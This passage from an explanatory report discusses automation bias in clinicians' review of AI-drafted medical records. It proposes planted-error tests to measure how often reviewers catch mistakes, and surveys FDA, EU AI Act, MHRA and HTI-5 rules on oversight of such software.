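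- When the clinician tries to sign or close the draft, the software reveals the error and shows her the correct version to review. Some of her other edits may have depended on the error.
- Staff know that the hospital plants errors and have agreed to it, managers do not use the results for discipline, and a safety committee can stop the programme at any time.

These conditions rule out planting most of the serious errors. The hospital can still plant less dangerous errors in live work, such as a wrong date for a past operation in a routine letter, and put the same errors into its simulation. If clinicians catch 60% of them in the simulation but only 40% in live work, they would probably also catch a wrong blood thinner less often in live work than in the simulation.

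The number of planted errors can be small. If a clinic's 20 doctors each review 20 drafts a day, planting one error in every 200 drafts means two a day, and the clinic would reach 51 in about five working weeks. At three and a half minutes for each repeated review, the repeated reviews would take the whole clinic seven minutes a day. Loss of trust may be a bigger problem, since some doctors will object to software that deliberately shows them something false about their own patients.

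### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a law that exempts some software for health professionals. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
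3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends in non-binding guidance that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs and how they built and tested it. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data, without overloading the reader. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. FDA cites automation bias as a reason for this interpretation, and says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their product meets the criterion.

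This criterion concerns whether a clinician could check the advice. A summary with a link for every sentence could satisfy it and still do badly on a planted-error test, which measures whether clinicians actually check. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also notes that FDA has not explained when a decision is "time critical". A sepsis alert presumably is and a routine discharge summary presumably is not, although a doctor with 20 summaries and half an hour left has no time to review them either.

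FDA also relies on review when it relaxes its rules. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, with a specific diagnosis, for a professional to "review, revise and finalize".

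Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

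*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. With drafts, for example, a provider can warn a hospital about automation bias, but only the hospital can decide how many each doctor has to sign.

Article 14 does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The rules may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a pending proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

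On 29 July 2026, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) clarified when AI scribes count as medical devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a product that only transcribes, summarises or drafts a letter or discharge summary for a clinician to review is not a medical device. The same product becomes one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", or if it suggests diagnoses. A scribe that saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself is also a device.

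The MHRA tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design first and to treat warnings as the weakest measure. That is good advice for any drafting product, but the guidance covers only how to decide whether a scribe is a device and, if so, which class it belongs to. For other scribes in England, NHS England asks organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and make sure that users approve outputs before anyone acts on them. NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and it checks only that their submissions are complete.

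Australia's health-care safety commission issued guidance on scribes in 2025. As Bala quotes it, the guidance warns that clinicians are "susceptible to automation bias" when they accept a scribe's output as accurate and complete, and makes them responsible for the accuracy of what enters the record. Like an attestation, assigning responsibility does not by itself help clinicians catch errors.

### The dispute over lighter rules

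The sharpest disagreement in the United States is over HTI-5, a rule that the government's health-IT office, ASTP/ONC, proposed in December 2025. The office certifies electronic record systems, and its existing "safety-enhanced design" requirement encourages developers to test their products with doctors and nurses. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists this requirement and one on quality management for removal as soon as a final rule takes effect. HealthDay reports that the proposal would also end "model cards", which let clinicians look up the data behind an AI tool. The rule was still a proposal in late August 2026.

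Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports the government's argument that developers have already widely adopted these practices and that certifying them is no longer worth the cost. The government estimates that the proposal would save a total of $1.53 billion and about 4,000 hours of work per developer in the first year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS targets information blocking, certification cuts in new rule*. These estimates cover the whole proposal, so they do not show what user testing costs.

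Supporters also expect lighter rules to help smaller companies. According to a 2022 study cited by HealthDay, two vendors held more than 70% of the hospital market for record systems. If compliance costs keep competitors out, hospitals have less power to demand a better design. The administration also says that few clinicians used the model cards, which is plausible given how few source links the Norwegian physicians opened.

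Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital system MedStar Health, told KFF Health News that there is "currently no safeguard in place" at the federal level to vet scribe software. He fears that record systems will become harder to use safely. He gives the example of a doctor who orders Tylenol and has to choose among 30 versions with different doses and purposes. Testing the list with a few doctors would expose the problem before a patient got the wrong dose, but a developer who already knows the list might never notice it.

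It is unclear how much the proposal would change. Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health, which makes record systems, thinks developers would still have to test with users but would no longer have to report the results. If she is right, developers would still do most of the work, and hospitals would lose a way to compare products. If developers could stop testing, the safety of the change would depend on whether good practice is now routine, as the government claims.

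A similar argument followed the British decision on scribes. techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's trade association, welcomes the clarity of the guidance. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that regulators may treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. It adds that a summary which informs diagnosis or treatment is decision support "in all but name". BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports another complaint, that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

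The critics are right that a summary can do as much harm as a piece of advice. If the invented discharge summary continues the apixaban, it matters little to the patient whether the maker called the software administrative. But device regulation might not have exposed the danger, because a manufacturer could show that its drafts were accurate without showing that clinicians caught the remaining errors. Hospitals need not wait for regulators to ask for that evidence. Before it buys, a hospital can require the vendor to supply the results of a planted-error test, including the error rate, the time limits and the catch rate for each kind of error. It can then run a smaller test with its own staff.
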